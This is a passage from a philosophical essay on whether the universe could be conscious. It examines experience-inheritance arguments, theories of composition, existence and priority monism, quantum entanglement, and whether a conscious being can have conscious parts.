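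The same choice arises in the argument for a conscious universe. If "conscious" means "is conscious or has a conscious part", the argument is valid without assuming physicalism or evolution. A part of a part is also a part of the whole, so anything that contains a person contains that person's conscious brain. But the argument then shows only that the universe contains consciousness, in the sense described in the opening section.

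If "conscious" is meant literally, so that there is something it is like to be the universe, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow without a substantive principle such as Experience Inheritance. The argument persuades most easily when people use the first meaning to judge whether it is valid, but then read its conclusion literally.

One could try to avoid the choice by saying that the universe is conscious derivatively. Roelofs distinguishes two meanings of this. A thing might get a property from something else and still really have it, as the car really is dented. Or it might not really have the property, as with the demographer's children. Roelofs's test is whether our own experiences could be derivative in the intended sense. If you get your toothache from your brain and it still hurts *you*, then derivative consciousness can be real consciousness, and the universe might have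 some, though we would still need a principle implying that it does. If your toothache couldn't be derivative in the intended sense, then the claim about the universe has only the second, trivial meaning.

### The argument that no sharp line exists

The strongest case for Experience Inheritance assumes that consciousness is a fundamental property, one of the basic ingredients of the world. Roelofs argues from this assumption as follows.

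1. Human beings are conscious because the matter they consist of is conscious.
2. A human being and a table differ only by degrees. Between matter arranged like a brain and matter arranged like a table leg, there is a long series of arrangements, each hardly different from the next.
3. If people inherit consciousness from their parts and tables don't, the series must contain a boundary, which is either blurred or sharp.
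4. It can't be blurred, because only non-fundamental properties can have blurred boundaries.
5. It can't be sharp, because any particular place for it would be arbitrary.
6. So there is no boundary, and every whole with conscious parts inherits their consciousness, including the solar system and the universe.

Line 4 is the least obvious. Baldness has a blurred boundary, but that isn't mysterious, because each person has an exact number of hairs. A borderline case is just a number that we haven't decided how to classify. If consciousness is fundamental, it has no such underlying scale. Roelofs similarly asks what it could be like for it to be indeterminate whether experiences are had together.

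Roelofs credits the longer version of the argument to Goff. In *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, Goff (2014) addresses property dualists, who accept non-physical mental properties. He argues that this view, combined with the popular theory that vagueness is in our language and not in the world, implies that it can never be vague whether a thing is conscious. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, the laws that connect matter with mind must then be so exact that a slight adjustment to one particle could determine whether an object is conscious. Goff finds this deeply implausible and argues for panpsychism instead.

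An opponent could run the same series in reverse and argue that since tables aren't conscious and no small step can make the difference, people aren't conscious either. But we have better evidence that people are conscious than that tables aren't, so the panpsychist direction is more reasonable, provided the steps in between are sound.

Perkins, in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind, argues that strong forms of dualism can't accommodate borderline cases of consciousness, which supports line 4. Simon's *What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?* examines a premise Goff uses to reach that line, that our general concept of consciousness directly acquaints us with the property itself. Without that premise, "conscious" might be vague in the ordinary way, however vivid a particular pain is.

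Michael Tye offers a way to reject the last step. According to a review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness Through the Looking Glass*, he holds that all the simplest physical things have a basic ingredient he calls consciousness\*. A whole inherits it only if the whole is a "poised representation", roughly a state that represents something and is ready to affect thought and action. Tye holds that consciousness\* has no borderline cases, so he accepts a sharp boundary. The reviewer doubts that this escapes the objections Tye makes to his rivals, and readiness to affect thought may not have a sharp boundary. Still, Tye's view shows that someone can attribute a form of consciousness to every particle without attributing it to the galaxy.

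Ordinary physicalists can reject line 1. They think consciousness, like being a good listener, is a complicated pattern in how something works, and that it can have borderline cases because it isn't fundamental. So the argument does little to repair the inference from physicalism to a conscious universe. It replaces the physicalism that most scientists have in mind with panpsychism.

### Do fundamental properties always pass to wholes?

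Panpsychists could skip the series of small steps and argue directly that fundamental properties pass from parts to wholes. Roelofs's comparison with mass, which he extends to taking up space, suggests this argument.

Other basic properties in physics are less helpful. Electrons have a kind of angular momentum called spin, and quarks come in types called flavours, such as up and strange. A table doesn't have a flavour just because a quark in one of its legs has one. Roelofs admits that the general claim is hard to accept if the fundamental properties are the ones listed in fundamental physics. He therefore counts a property as fundamental if we need to grasp it before we can understand the others, and his physical examples are location, time and causal power. Those do seem to pass from parts to wholes. But this definition makes the comparison much narrower, and readers who think that fundamental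 properties are whatever physics says they are will have no reason to accept it.

A further argument uses the idea that a whole is nothing over and above its parts. If the parts have a fundamental property, there seems to be no separate thing that could lack it. This works best for people who think that a whole *is* its parts taken together. Roelofs says the version for everyone else is somewhat unsatisfying, and allows that positive evidence against wholes inheriting experience from their parts could defeat it in that case.

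Some people will reasonably reject the conclusion and infer that the argument for it is flawed. Eric Schwitzgebel, who reviewed Roelofs's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that a person may be more confident that electrons aren't conscious than that any clever argument that they are is sound. This is roughly his own position, but he doesn't find it comfortable, because every well-developed theory of consciousness he knows of is bizarre in some way.

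### What the universe would get

If the argument succeeds, the universe has every experience that anyone has, but this adds no experience to the world. If you weigh 70 kilograms, that already includes your brain's 1.5, so you and your brain together don't weigh 71.5. Likewise, if you and the universe both have your toothache, there is still only one ache. Roelofs borrows David Lewis's example of an object made of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. Accepting that this object exists and is conscious doesn't add any gills or consciousness to the world.

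The universe would also have only bare experience, and Roelofs agrees with critics that this isn't the kind of consciousness most people find interesting. Someone who asks whether fish are conscious wants to know whether fish have a kind of inner life that matters, and saying that they are conscious in a sense that also applies to buckets doesn't answer the question.

The universe also wouldn't have a single point of view, because inheriting its parts' experiences doesn't mean experiencing them together. But Roelofs considers extending the no-sharp-line argument to whether experiences are had together. The causal links between experiences come in degrees, both within one brain and between people. If being experienced together is a fundamental relation whose boundary can be neither blurred nor arbitrary, perhaps all the experiences in the universe belong to one field of experience.

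Roelofs calls this claim "grotesquely counterintuitive" but doesn't rule it out. People's behaviour would provide no evidence for or against it, because this bare kind of togetherness has no distinctive effects. One can avoid the claim by analysing togetherness in terms of causal links, by allowing real vagueness in the world, or by accepting a sharp boundary. So the argument supports a cosmic subject only for someone who rejects all three options.

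### Pain, ease and opposite beliefs

Suppose that Ana has a migraine while Ben lies comfortably in a hammock. What does the universe inherit?

The distinction between additive and systemic properties explains why the universe would not have to be both in pain and free of pain. Having a pain is at least a candidate for an additive property, but being free of pain is systemic, because it concerns everything its bearer feels. The universe would therefore inherit Ana's migraine and Ben's pleasant warmth, but not Ben's freedom from pain. Those two feelings are compatible, since one person can have a headache and warm feet. The universe would have every pain that anyone has, and could be free of pain only if nobody had any.

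The two feelings wouldn't average out into mild discomfort either. Opposite charges can cancel because they pull the same object in opposite directions. Ana's pain and Ben's warmth don't have opposing effects on any one thing, so there is no net feeling for the universe to have.

Beliefs are harder because people can contradict each other. Ana believes that the last bus has gone, and Ben believes that it hasn't. In 1979, the philosopher William Lycan used such cases against machine functionalism, which identifies mental states with states of a program. Suppose that one cell in a brain fires whenever it receives a certain signal. We can describe the whole planet as doing the same thing if we count that signal as the planet's input and the firing as its output. By the same reasoning, anything that contains a person runs that person's program and so, according to machine functionalism, has all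 of that person's mental states. Lycan thought this absurd, because the larger system would have thousands of contradictory beliefs and would be conscious of all its parts' experiences while being strongly inclined to deny it. He concluded that functionalists must restrict what counts as an input or an output.

Roelofs agrees that wholes don't inherit every mental state, and answers Lycan's two problems by distinguishing *fully* having an experience from *basically* having it. To have it fully, a subject must meet whatever systemic requirements there are, such as having unified experiences that guide its behaviour. A subject can basically have an experience without meeting them. We expect one person's beliefs to be consistent because they interact. If Ana also came to believe that the bus hadn't gone, she would notice the clash and drop one of the beliefs. Her belief and Ben's never interact,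 so nothing would make the universe's beliefs consistent.

This is a good defence of Experience Inheritance, but it leaves the universe with something that is hardly a belief. Ana's belief makes her start walking home, but the universe doesn't start walking, draw conclusions or change its mind. At most it inherits what it feels like for Ana to be sure that the bus has gone.

The same distinction answers an old objection about telepathy, which Roelofs traces to the medieval Persian philosopher Avicenna and to William James. If the universe had Ana's migraine and could speak through any of our mouths, it should be able to report the migraine through Ben's. Nothing like this happens, which is supposed to show that the universe doesn't have our experiences. But an experience can be reported only if it reaches whatever does the talking, and Ana's migraine doesn't reach Ben's mouth. The absence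 of such reports counts against a universe that fully has our experiences, but not against one that has them only basically, because that universe would look from the outside exactly like one that has none.

Individuals are divided too, so the conflict doesn't show that no group of people can have mental states. Trudy Govier notes that Hume compared the self to a commonwealth, and that if individual selves are composite, there may be no special problem about giving groups the same kinds of properties as individuals. This is a good reason not to rule out group minds merely because groups have parts. But the people in a commonwealth respond to one another, while most of the universe doesn't respond to Ana or Ben. Under Conditional Experience Inheritance, the universe therefore inherits almost nothing of either's state of mind, and the conflict barely arises.

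If Experience Inheritance holds, the universe has even our thoughts about the universe. When an astronomer consciously thinks that the universe is expanding, the universe basically has that experience too. In that very thin sense, it would be thinking about itself, but it wouldn't know that it was. Roelofs doubts that it could even imagine what it is like to be the universe.

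## Whether the universe is a single thing

The universe can share a brain's toothache only if the universe is a single thing. Having a word for it doesn't show that it is. People who say they are late because of "the traffic" needn't believe in one enormous object made of cars. If "the universe" works the same way, it doesn't name anything that could have an experience.

Schaffer thinks that "the universe" names an object. He points out that ordinary language has a singular term for the cosmos and that cosmologists study it. This is some evidence, but traffic also has a singular name and is studied by engineers, and it is arguably just many vehicles. A cosmologist's equations might likewise describe many things together. Whether there is one big thing as well as the many small ones depends on when things make up a whole.

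### When several things make one

In *When Are Objects Parts?*, van Inwagen (1987) asks when objects compose something, which he calls the special composition question. If you were omnipotent and had some objects that don't overlap, such as a heap of bricks, what would you have to do to make them compose something? In his sense, non-overlapping things compose an object if they are all parts of it and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves. The question is only about when composition happens, so you could know the answer without knowing what composition is, just as you can know that every number except 0 has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is.

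One natural answer is that things compose something when they touch. Ten thousand scattered wooden blocks don't seem to compose anything, but if you stack them into a model of Salisbury Cathedral, they seem to compose the model. Van Inwagen rejects this answer because he denies that two people shaking hands compose a new two-headed object that perishes when they let go. He admits that he can't derive this denial from anything more obvious. He also considers whether things compose something when they are hard to separate, like a nut and bolt. Both answers would count against the universe being a single thing, because stars rarely touch and distant galaxies are moving apart.

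In *Material Beings* (1990), van Inwagen answers that some material objects compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them, as Sider (1993) states it in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*. On this view there are particles and organisms but no chairs or planets, and presumably no universe. Schaffer reports that van Inwagen accepts this consequence and treats "the world" as a plural term, rather like "the Joneses".

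On this answer, the part-to-whole argument fails at the premise that the universe has conscious parts. The activity of a brain's cells doesn't amount to a life of its own, so strictly there are no brains, only conscious animals. Those animals are parts of the universe only if the universe is alive. The Stoics would have accepted this, but anyone else would first have to show that the universe is alive, which is almost as surprising as the conclusion that it is conscious.

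Schaffer replies that the only views that leave out the universe are radical ones that also reject tables and chairs. That seems too quick, since someone could hold that parts form a whole only when they stick together, and so believe in chairs but reject the universe, whose parts don't.

### If nothing makes a whole

Nihilists about composition think that things never combine to form a larger thing. In their view, only partless particles exist, and where we see a table there are just particles arranged tablewise. Sider (2007), in *Against Monism*, explains that this view is hard to refute because particles arranged tablewise would look exactly like a table, and the evidence for molecules fits particles arranged molecule-wise equally well. Nihilists can also call "there is a table" correct in a loose sense, though not strictly true.

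If nihilists are right, there is no universe, and there are no brains or people either, unless people are partless souls. The argument must therefore be about particles in the plural. Its third line becomes the claim that some particles, the ones arranged Ana-wise, are *together* conscious, and its conclusion becomes the claim that all particles are together conscious.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. Four musicians can together play a string quartet that none of them could play alone, but that doesn't mean the seven thousand people in their town are together playing it. Dropping the universe from the argument only changes the faulty inference from one about part and whole to one about some things and all things. The argument supports only a plural version of containing consciousness, namely that some of the particles are together conscious.

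Nihilists also have trouble explaining Ana's migraine. No single particle has it, and on their view nothing else exists that could have it. They have to say either that many things can jointly have one pain or that a pain can exist without a subject. Anyone who finds both impossible has a good reason to reject nihilism, since Ana can be surer of her migraine than of any theory of parts.

### If any things make a whole

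Universalists, at the other extreme, think that any things at all compose something. Van Cleve (2008) defends this view in *The Moon and Sixpence*, whose title refers to the object composed of the moon and the six pennies on his desk. Lewis's trout-turkey is another such object.

Van Cleve argues that the alternatives are worse. Nihilists hold that composite things are only a manner of speaking. It seems possible that matter has no smallest parts, in which case everything would be composite and so only a manner of speaking, which Van Cleve finds absurd. Another alternative is that giving matter a new form creates a new object, as when someone makes snow into a snowball. Ernest Sosa defines a "snowdiscall" as a lump of snow with any shape between a ball and a disc. Squashing a snowball destroys the snowball but not the snowdiscall, which was in your hand all along. By the same reasoning, your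 hand contained infinitely many objects made of the same snow.

Universalists can avoid this by adding that the same parts never compose two different things. The number of objects then depends only on the number of particles. Three particles give seven objects (each particle, each pair and the trio), and *n* particles give 2ⁿ − 1.

On this view, the universe certainly exists, since it is the object composed of everything, but any other collection of things also composes an object. Van Cleve says that to agree with him you need only accept that there is a parcel of matter consisting of the moon and the pennies, even if you don't find it "very thinglike". The universe might be no more thinglike than that parcel.

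Given a brain with a toothache, the moon and the six pennies, there are 128 objects made up of the whole brain and some, all or none of the other seven items. If wholes inherit experiences unconditionally, all 128 have the toothache. The universe has it too, but only as the largest member of an absurdly long list. Under a conditional rule, the universe would have almost none of it.

Universalism also implies that the universe would exist however its matter was arranged. Van Cleve says that a sum, the kind of object universalism describes, lasts as long as its parts do, however "finely chopped, or widely scattered" they are. If someone ground up every brain, the sum of all matter would still exist, but on most physicalist views nothing in it would be conscious. So being a sum isn't enough to make the universe conscious.

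This also causes trouble for the idea that the universe becomes conscious after billions of years. Particles come into and go out of existence all the time, so the sum of today's matter isn't the sum that existed before life began. The idea requires a universe that can survive a change of parts, as a cat can, and universalism doesn't establish that there is one.

### If a whole just is its parts

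Donald Baxter and a few other philosophers hold that every whole just is its parts, a view called composition as identity. A half-dozen eggs, for example, just is the six eggs, and doesn't seem to be a seventh item in the box. On this view, the universe just is the things in it. That seems to help the argument, because whatever is true of those things should then be true of the universe, without any special rule that wholes inherit properties from their parts.

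The trouble appears when the premises are set out:

1. Ana is one of the things in the universe.
2. Ana is conscious.
3. The universe is identical to the things in it, taken together.

Line 3 allows us to replace "the things in the universe" with "the universe" wherever the phrase occurs, but it doesn't occur in line 2. We can combine lines 1 and 2 into "the things in the universe include a conscious thing", and then infer "the universe includes a conscious thing". This shows only that the universe contains consciousness. To infer "the universe is conscious", we would need "the things in the universe are conscious", which doesn't follow from one of them being conscious. Similarly, if one member of a couple is pregnant, it doesn't follow that they are pregnant.

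Even "they are conscious" is ambiguous. It could mean that each of them is conscious, as a panpsychist might say of all particles. That wouldn't be enough either, since each egg in a half-dozen can weigh 60 grams without the half-dozen weighing 60 grams. The identity would imply a conscious universe only if its contents were conscious *collectively*, and no one has shown that by pointing out that Ana is conscious.

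Philosophers have also objected to the view itself. Lewis wrote, "What's true of the many is not exactly what's true of the one," because they are many and it is one. Schaffer adds that a circle is composed of its two semicircles, and equally of its four quadrants. If the circle were identical to the semicircles and also to the quadrants, two things would be identical to four.

### If the universe is the only thing

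Existence monists believe that only one concrete object exists. As Schaffer points out, this doesn't imply that the object is the universe. But Terence Horgan and Matjaž Potrč, probably the view's leading living defenders, identify it with the whole universe and call it the "blobject". According to Schaffer, they hold that the blobject varies enormously from place to place but has no genuine parts.

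Spinoza held that there is one substance and that particular things are modes, or ways that the substance is. Scholars dispute whether this makes him an existence monist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He may have thought that particular things exist but depend on the whole.

Existence monism gives a short, valid proof that the universe is conscious. Let C mean "is concrete", F mean "is conscious" and *u* be the universe:

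1. Every concrete thing is the universe: ∀x(Cx → x = u).
2. Some concrete thing is conscious: ∃x(Cx ∧ Fx).
3. So the universe is conscious: Fu.

The argument is valid. By line 2, something is conscious, and by line 1, that thing is the universe, so the universe is conscious. The proof needs no rule about when wholes share the properties of their parts, because the universe has no parts.

But line 1 is very hard to accept. Given any two people, an existence monist must say that at least one of them doesn't exist, that at least one isn't concrete, or that they are the same thing. Line 1 also contradicts the original argument, which began by saying that brains are parts of the universe. So existence monism replaces the part-to-whole argument with a different one rather than repairing it.

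One argument for line 1 is about causes. Suppose a rock breaks a window. The state of the whole universe, together with the laws of nature, is enough to explain what the universe does next, so we can give the explanation without mentioning a rock or a window as separate things. If we shouldn't believe in things that explanations don't need, we shouldn't believe in rocks or windows. Schaffer's best reply is that simplicity counts against extra *basic* things, and that believing in a merely derivative rock does little harm.

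Horgan and Potrč rely more on vagueness. When a cat's hair is coming loose, it can be unclear whether the hair is still part of the cat. They argue that vague boundaries would lead to a contradiction, so real objects can't have them and there are no cats. They then prefer the simplest precise inventory of what exists, which has a single item. Lowe, in *Ontological Vagueness, Existence Monism and Metaphysical Realism*, denies that vagueness in the world is impossible. Even if he is wrong, the vagueness argument is persuasive only if its premises are more certain than the existence of two people, and they don't seem to be.

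Accepting line 1 also makes line 2 less secure. Horgan and Potrč hold that "there is a table in the kitchen" can be true because of what the universe is like in that region, even though no table exists. In a phrase of Schaffer's that Sider repeats, the universe is "tabley-here", but that doesn't make the universe a table. If "Ana has a migraine" is true only in the same way, the universe is migrainey-here, and it doesn't follow that the universe has a migraine. The proof requires line 2 to be strictly true, but on the theory that supplies line 1, most such sentences can be true only in a looser sense.

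An existence monist can answer that pain is different from tables. Something can look like a table without being one, but if it feels to Ana as though her head hurts, then it hurts. If a pain strictly exists and must belong to something, and the universe is the only thing that exists, then the universe is in pain. This is a good answer for people who think that experiences need subjects. It implies that the universe literally has experiences, and has them directly rather than inheriting them from anything smaller.

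Even then, the proof wouldn't establish a cosmic subject, because it doesn't show that the universe feels Ana's migraine and Ben's warmth together. Ludwig Jaskolla and Alexander Buck combine existence monism with the view that the universe is a subject of experience. Nagasawa and Wager describe this combination in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism* and note that its starting point is highly controversial.

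### If the universe is the most basic thing

Priority monism is compatible with Ana and Ben existing as two people. Schaffer, its main modern defender, introduces it by asking whether a circle depends on its semicircles or they depend on it. He thinks the semicircles depend on the circle and are just arbitrary divisions of it. A heap of sand, by contrast, seems to depend on its grains. Schaffer holds that the universe is like the circle, in that its many parts all depend on it and it depends on none of them. His opponents, the priority pluralists, usually take the smallest particles to be basic. The two sides can agree about exactly which things exist.

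Being basic doesn't make the universe conscious. Most pluralists who take particles to be basic don't think particles have feelings. The universe also doesn't acquire the properties of the things that depend on it. For example, a semicircle has a straight edge and two corners, and the circle has neither, even if the semicircle depends on the circle.

Schaffer explicitly leaves deities and spirits out of his thesis. Nagasawa and Wager propose a basic cosmic consciousness, but they say that neither their proposal nor priority monism depends on the other. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* (Wager 2020) later combines the two, with panpsychism as a separate commitment.

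### The argument from entanglement

Schaffer's main scientific argument for priority monism comes from quantum mechanics. Electrons have a property called spin, and when someone measures it along a chosen direction, the result is always either "up" or "down". Two electrons can be in a joint state that physicists write as

(1/√2) |↑⟩₁|↓⟩₂ − (1/√2) |↓⟩₁|↑⟩₂

The first term stands for electron 1 being up and electron 2 down, and the second for the reverse. Squaring the number in front of each term gives the probability of that outcome, which is one half. There is no term for both electrons being up or both being down, so measuring them along that direction always gives opposite results, however far apart they are.

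Two electrons are entangled when, in the standard quantum description, the pair has a definite spin state before measurement but neither electron has one of its own. They behave a little like a pair of gloves in two boxes. If you open one box and find the left glove, the other must contain the right one. But unlike the electrons' spins, each glove's handedness was definite all along.

Suppose you knew the state of each of two electrons separately and the distance between them. You would know that each had an even chance of being measured as spin up, but that is compatible with the two results always differing, always matching, or matching half the time. So the facts about each electron on its own don't determine the facts about the pair.

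Schaffer builds the following argument on this:

1. The universe is one entangled system.
2. Entangled systems are fundamental wholes.
3. So the universe is a fundamental whole.

He supports line 1 by arguing that everything became entangled by interacting in the Big Bang, and that the Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how quantum states change, preserves the entanglement. He also points out that if the universe has a quantum state, it is almost certain to be entangled, because nearly all the mathematically possible states are. For line 2, he relies on the principle that copying the basic things and the basic relations between them must copy everything. A list of particles, with their own properties and their distances from one another, fails this test because it leaves out how the results of measuring them are correlated.

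Line 1 depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, quantum states collapse in a way that breaks entanglement. On others, a system has a quantum state only relative to something outside it, so the universe as a whole has no quantum state.

Against line 2, pluralists can add entanglement to the blueprint as a basic relation between particles, alongside distance. Schaffer thinks this is their best reply but raises two objections. First, in quantum field theory, which physicists use for particles at high speeds, there may be no definite number of particles, which is awkward if everything else depends on particles. Second, quantum mechanics treats the total spin of a silver atom just like the spin of something with no parts, which suggests that spin is a single property of the whole atom and not a relation among its components. *Quantum mechanics and priority monism*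 (Calosi 2014) criticises the argument in detail. Schaffer reports Calosi's suggestion that in a three-particle system, one particle could have a basic relation to the pair formed by the other two. He replies that pluralists don't regard a pair as basic, so it's odd for them to include it in a basic relation.

Schaffer's argument from entanglement is therefore serious but unsettled. Even if it succeeds, it shows that the universe has a kind of unity with no obvious connection to experience. Two entangled electrons in a laboratory have the same kind of unity. On Schaffer's account, the universe was entangled long before brains existed and would remain so if every living thing died.

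Schaffer also argues from the possibility that matter has no smallest parts. If so, there would be no ultimate parts for everything to depend on, but there would still be an ultimate whole. Einar Bohn has replied that it might also be possible for everything to be part of something larger, so that there is no ultimate whole. Schaffer finds this hard to conceive. If our world were like that, there would be only larger and larger regions, and no universe as a whole that could be conscious.

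### Sider's objections to monism

Sider argues against existence monism and priority monism together. He takes priority monists to hold that only the universe has fundamental properties, and asks us to imagine a world consisting of one four-by-four-pixel computer screen, with each pixel either on or off. The screen can be in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, states. Pluralists can easily explain this number as the result of sixteen pixels with two options each. For a monist, the fundamental properties belong to the whole screen, so it's just a fact that there are 65,536 of them. A monist also can't easily explain why a screen with *n* pixels always has 2ⁿ states.

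The objection also applies to minds. If each of sixteen people is either awake or in a dreamless sleep, there are 65,536 possible combinations, and the obvious explanation for that number is that there are sixteen people.

Sider then considers a screen with only two pixels. If the pixels are distinct individuals, there may be four states, because "first on, second off" differs from "first off, second on". He thinks a monist can count only three: both on, both off, and one on and one off. This could affect predictions. If all the states are equally likely, the chance of getting one on and one off is a half with four states and a third with three.

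*Monism and statespace*, a paper from 2013, answers that a monist can explain such facts by appealing to the world's properties instead of its parts. Sider (2008), in *Monism and Statespace Structure*, had already accepted that monists could do something like this by saying that the possible properties of the whole universe have their own structure, which exactly mirrors the pluralist's points of space and time. But he thinks this has troublesome commitments. We explain the size of a balloon by the gas inside it, and the behaviour of the gas by its particles. A pluralist can stop there and call the facts about the particles fundamental, but a monist has to trace them back to the universe as a whole.

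In Sider's version of priority monism, only the universe has fundamental properties. If consciousness is a fundamental property, as many panpsychists think, then the universe is conscious if anything is. It also follows that Ana isn't conscious, at least not in the same sense, which is odd because her consciousness was the evidence that anything is conscious. Schaffer's own version doesn't imply this, because it ranks objects, not properties, by how fundamental they are.

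### Which views support which reading

| View | Containing consciousness | Inherited consciousness | Cosmic subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilism | Only in the plural: some particles are together conscious | No, because there is no universe | No, for the same reason |
| Only organisms are wholes | Only in the plural: some of the things that exist are conscious | No, unless the universe is alive | No, unless the universe is alive |
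| Universalism | Yes | Only with an unconditional inheritance rule | No support |
| Composition as identity | Yes | Only with an inheritance rule | Only if all things are collectively conscious, with one unified experience |
| Existence monism | Only loosely, because the universe has no parts | No, but the universe has experiences directly if anything strictly has them | Only with a further argument that its experiences are unified |
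| Priority monism | Yes | Only with an inheritance rule | Only with a further premise that the basic thing has a unified experience |

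## Whether one conscious being can be part of another

People are conscious parts of the universe, and an opponent can use that fact to argue that the universe isn't conscious:

1. No subject has another subject as a part.
2. Ana is a subject.
3. Ana is part of the universe.
4. So the universe is not a subject.

The argument is valid, and lines 2 and 3 are the same facts that the part-to-whole argument starts from. Its soundness therefore depends on line 1, which says that no conscious being can be part of another. If true, line 1 would rule out inherited consciousness as well as a cosmic subject, because a universe that had Ana's migraine would be a subject with Ana inside it. It wouldn't rule out containing consciousness.

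Philosophers have proposed several rules about conscious things with conscious parts, but most of them are too weak to support line 1.

### Swarms of bees

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. On this view, a creature is in pain if it has a state with the right connections to its senses, behaviour and other states, so an octopus and a human can both be in pain, however different their brains are. But a group of animals might also have the right connections. Putnam therefore added the condition that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that separately have the kind of organisation pain requires. He says this is meant to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain.

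Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls this sort of stipulation ad hoc and points out that it is ambiguous. On one reading, it excludes only wholes whose parts are all sentient. That wouldn't exclude a robot controlled by a crowd of tiny people, because the robot's metal body isn't sentient. It also wouldn't exclude the universe, most of which isn't sentient unless panpsychism is true.

The clause might instead exclude any whole with even one sentient part. That would exclude the universe, but Block objects that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites would then be unable to feel pain. These examples aren't decisive, because a worm in your gut may be inside you without being part of you, like a swallowed coin, and philosophers disagree about whether a foetus is part of its mother.

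Block also considers a compromise, on which a thing can't feel pain if it has parts that both have the right organisation themselves and play a crucial role in organising the whole. This rules out pain in the robot, because its tiny crew runs it, but not in the universe, because people play no crucial role in organising the galaxies.

François Kammerer's rule is even narrower. As Eric Schwitzgebel summarises it in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), a large thing isn't conscious if it acts as though it were conscious only because smaller things inside it consciously represent the whole. Kammerer aimed this at the suggestion that the United States is conscious. A country might behave like a single agent because its citizens think about it, but the universe doesn't behave like an agent, and its expansion doesn't depend on anyone thinking about it.

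### A person minus one atom

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has the property don't have it themselves. Being a house is an example. A house would still be a house if it lost a window, but while the window is in place, the rest of the house isn't a second house, since otherwise one building would count as many houses. Sider thinks that being conscious is also maximal.

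His example is Martha, who has all her fingers. "Martha-minus" is all of Martha except her right index finger. It has a working brain, yet we don't say that two conscious beings are sitting in Martha's chair. We also don't count Martha minus one atom in the middle of her brain as a second conscious being.

Trenton Merricks used cases like this against the view that atoms determine everything about the objects they make up. Suppose Mary has lost her right index finger and is otherwise just like Martha. Mary and Martha-minus then match atom for atom, but Mary is conscious and Martha-minus isn't. If consciousness depends only on what a thing is like in itself, then the atoms and their arrangement don't determine whether a thing is conscious.

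Sider replies that consciousness depends partly on a thing's surroundings. A lump in the middle of a boulder isn't a rock, but an exact copy of it on a beach would be. On his view, Martha-minus meets every internal requirement for consciousness, which he calls being conscious\*. The only reason it doesn't count as conscious is that it is part of something slightly larger that is also conscious\*.

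In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks (2003) replies that introducing a new word doesn't eliminate the extra beings. If many of them are thinking his thoughts, some would not survive a haircut, so getting one would be a bit like committing murder. He finds this unbelievable. Sider sees no problem, because these beings share a brain and have all the same thoughts, so they don't interfere with each other. Roelofs also defends the idea of many overlapping minds, arguing that they are no more troubling than many overlapping physical objects.

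Physicalists may have to accept that one conscious being can be part of another. Segal argues in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* that if human beings are material objects, then there are millions of conscious subjects wherever we thought there was one. Many of these would be parts of others, as Martha-minus is part of Martha.

Even if consciousness is maximal, the universe could still be conscious, because maximality concerns only large parts, and Ana's mass is only about 10⁻²³ of the Earth's. Merricks notes that Sider's account isn't meant to rule out billions of conscious beings making up a larger conscious\* being, as cells make up a body.

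In another version of Sider's rule, only the largest conscious thing in the vicinity counts as conscious. This version helps the opponent even less, because it disqualifies the smaller thing. If the universe had everything that consciousness requires, it would be the largest such thing, and Ana would not count. Her migraine would hurt just as much, and we would only have to stop calling her "conscious" in Sider's strict sense.

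### Tiny people in spaceships

So the argument requires a ban on nesting, however small the parts and whatever they do. The blog post *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination* (2019) connects one motive for such a ban with an argument that Plotinus, Ibn Sina and Descartes all gave in some form. They reasoned that material things are divisible, but a mind has a special unity that makes it indivisible, so a mind can't be material. Few people argue like this now, but the post suggests that the same intuition makes bans on nesting attractive.

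This is awkward support for a physicalist. Roelofs's thesis separates three claims that the old argument tends to conflate: that subjects have no parts at all, that subjects have no parts that are subjects, and that the experiences of a subject's parts never explain its own. Each claim implies the one after it. Anyone who thinks that subjects are brains or animals must reject the first claim, and needs a separate reason to think that none of the parts is a subject. Integrated information theory's exclusion rule provides one, but its strength depends on how well supported the theory is.

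Block's best counterexample to such bans begins in a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible, so intelligent creatures can be much smaller than our electrons. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons, protons and other particles, and fly them in huge fleets that behave exactly like oxygen, carbon and so on. You arrive without knowing any of this and found a colony. You breathe the "oxygen" and eat plants grown in the local "soil". Your body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, so after a few years you consist mainly of tiny crewed spaceships.

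Block thinks you would feel pain and think just as you did before. The electrochemical processes in your synapses would be unaffected, and as far as anyone knows, only changes that affect those processes affect the mind.

A defender of the ban could insist that you would lose consciousness, even though you would still complain about your toothache as usual. But the ban has another strange consequence. If it were true, you could infer from having a headache, and so being conscious, that no electron in your head has a conscious crew or any feelings of its own. You would have learned something about electrons, and refuted panpsychism, without studying electrons at all. The argument against a conscious universe applies the same inference to something larger than you.

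The ban on conscious beings having conscious parts also has an odd consequence. Suppose that the universe was conscious before there was life. Under the ban, it would have stopped being conscious when the first worm felt something. This is no problem for someone who is sure that the universe was never conscious, but it is hard to see why one worm's small pain should end the universe's consciousness.

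So the full ban is probably false, but Block's case doesn't support a conscious universe. We think the colonist is conscious because the colonist has an ordinary human brain. Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The crews affect only what the colonist's particles are made of, not how the colonist's brain processes information. The example shows that a conscious thing could have conscious parts, but leaves open whether having conscious parts ever *makes* something conscious.

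### A hundred feelings and twelve words

William James gave the best-known reason to doubt that minds can add up to a larger mind. In a passage from *Principles of Psychology*, which Chalmers quotes in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, James imagines a hundred feelings packed together as closely as possible. Each remains the same separate feeling, with no awareness of the others. He then imagines twelve men in a row, each thinking hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence. Neither the row nor any man in it is conscious of the whole sentence.

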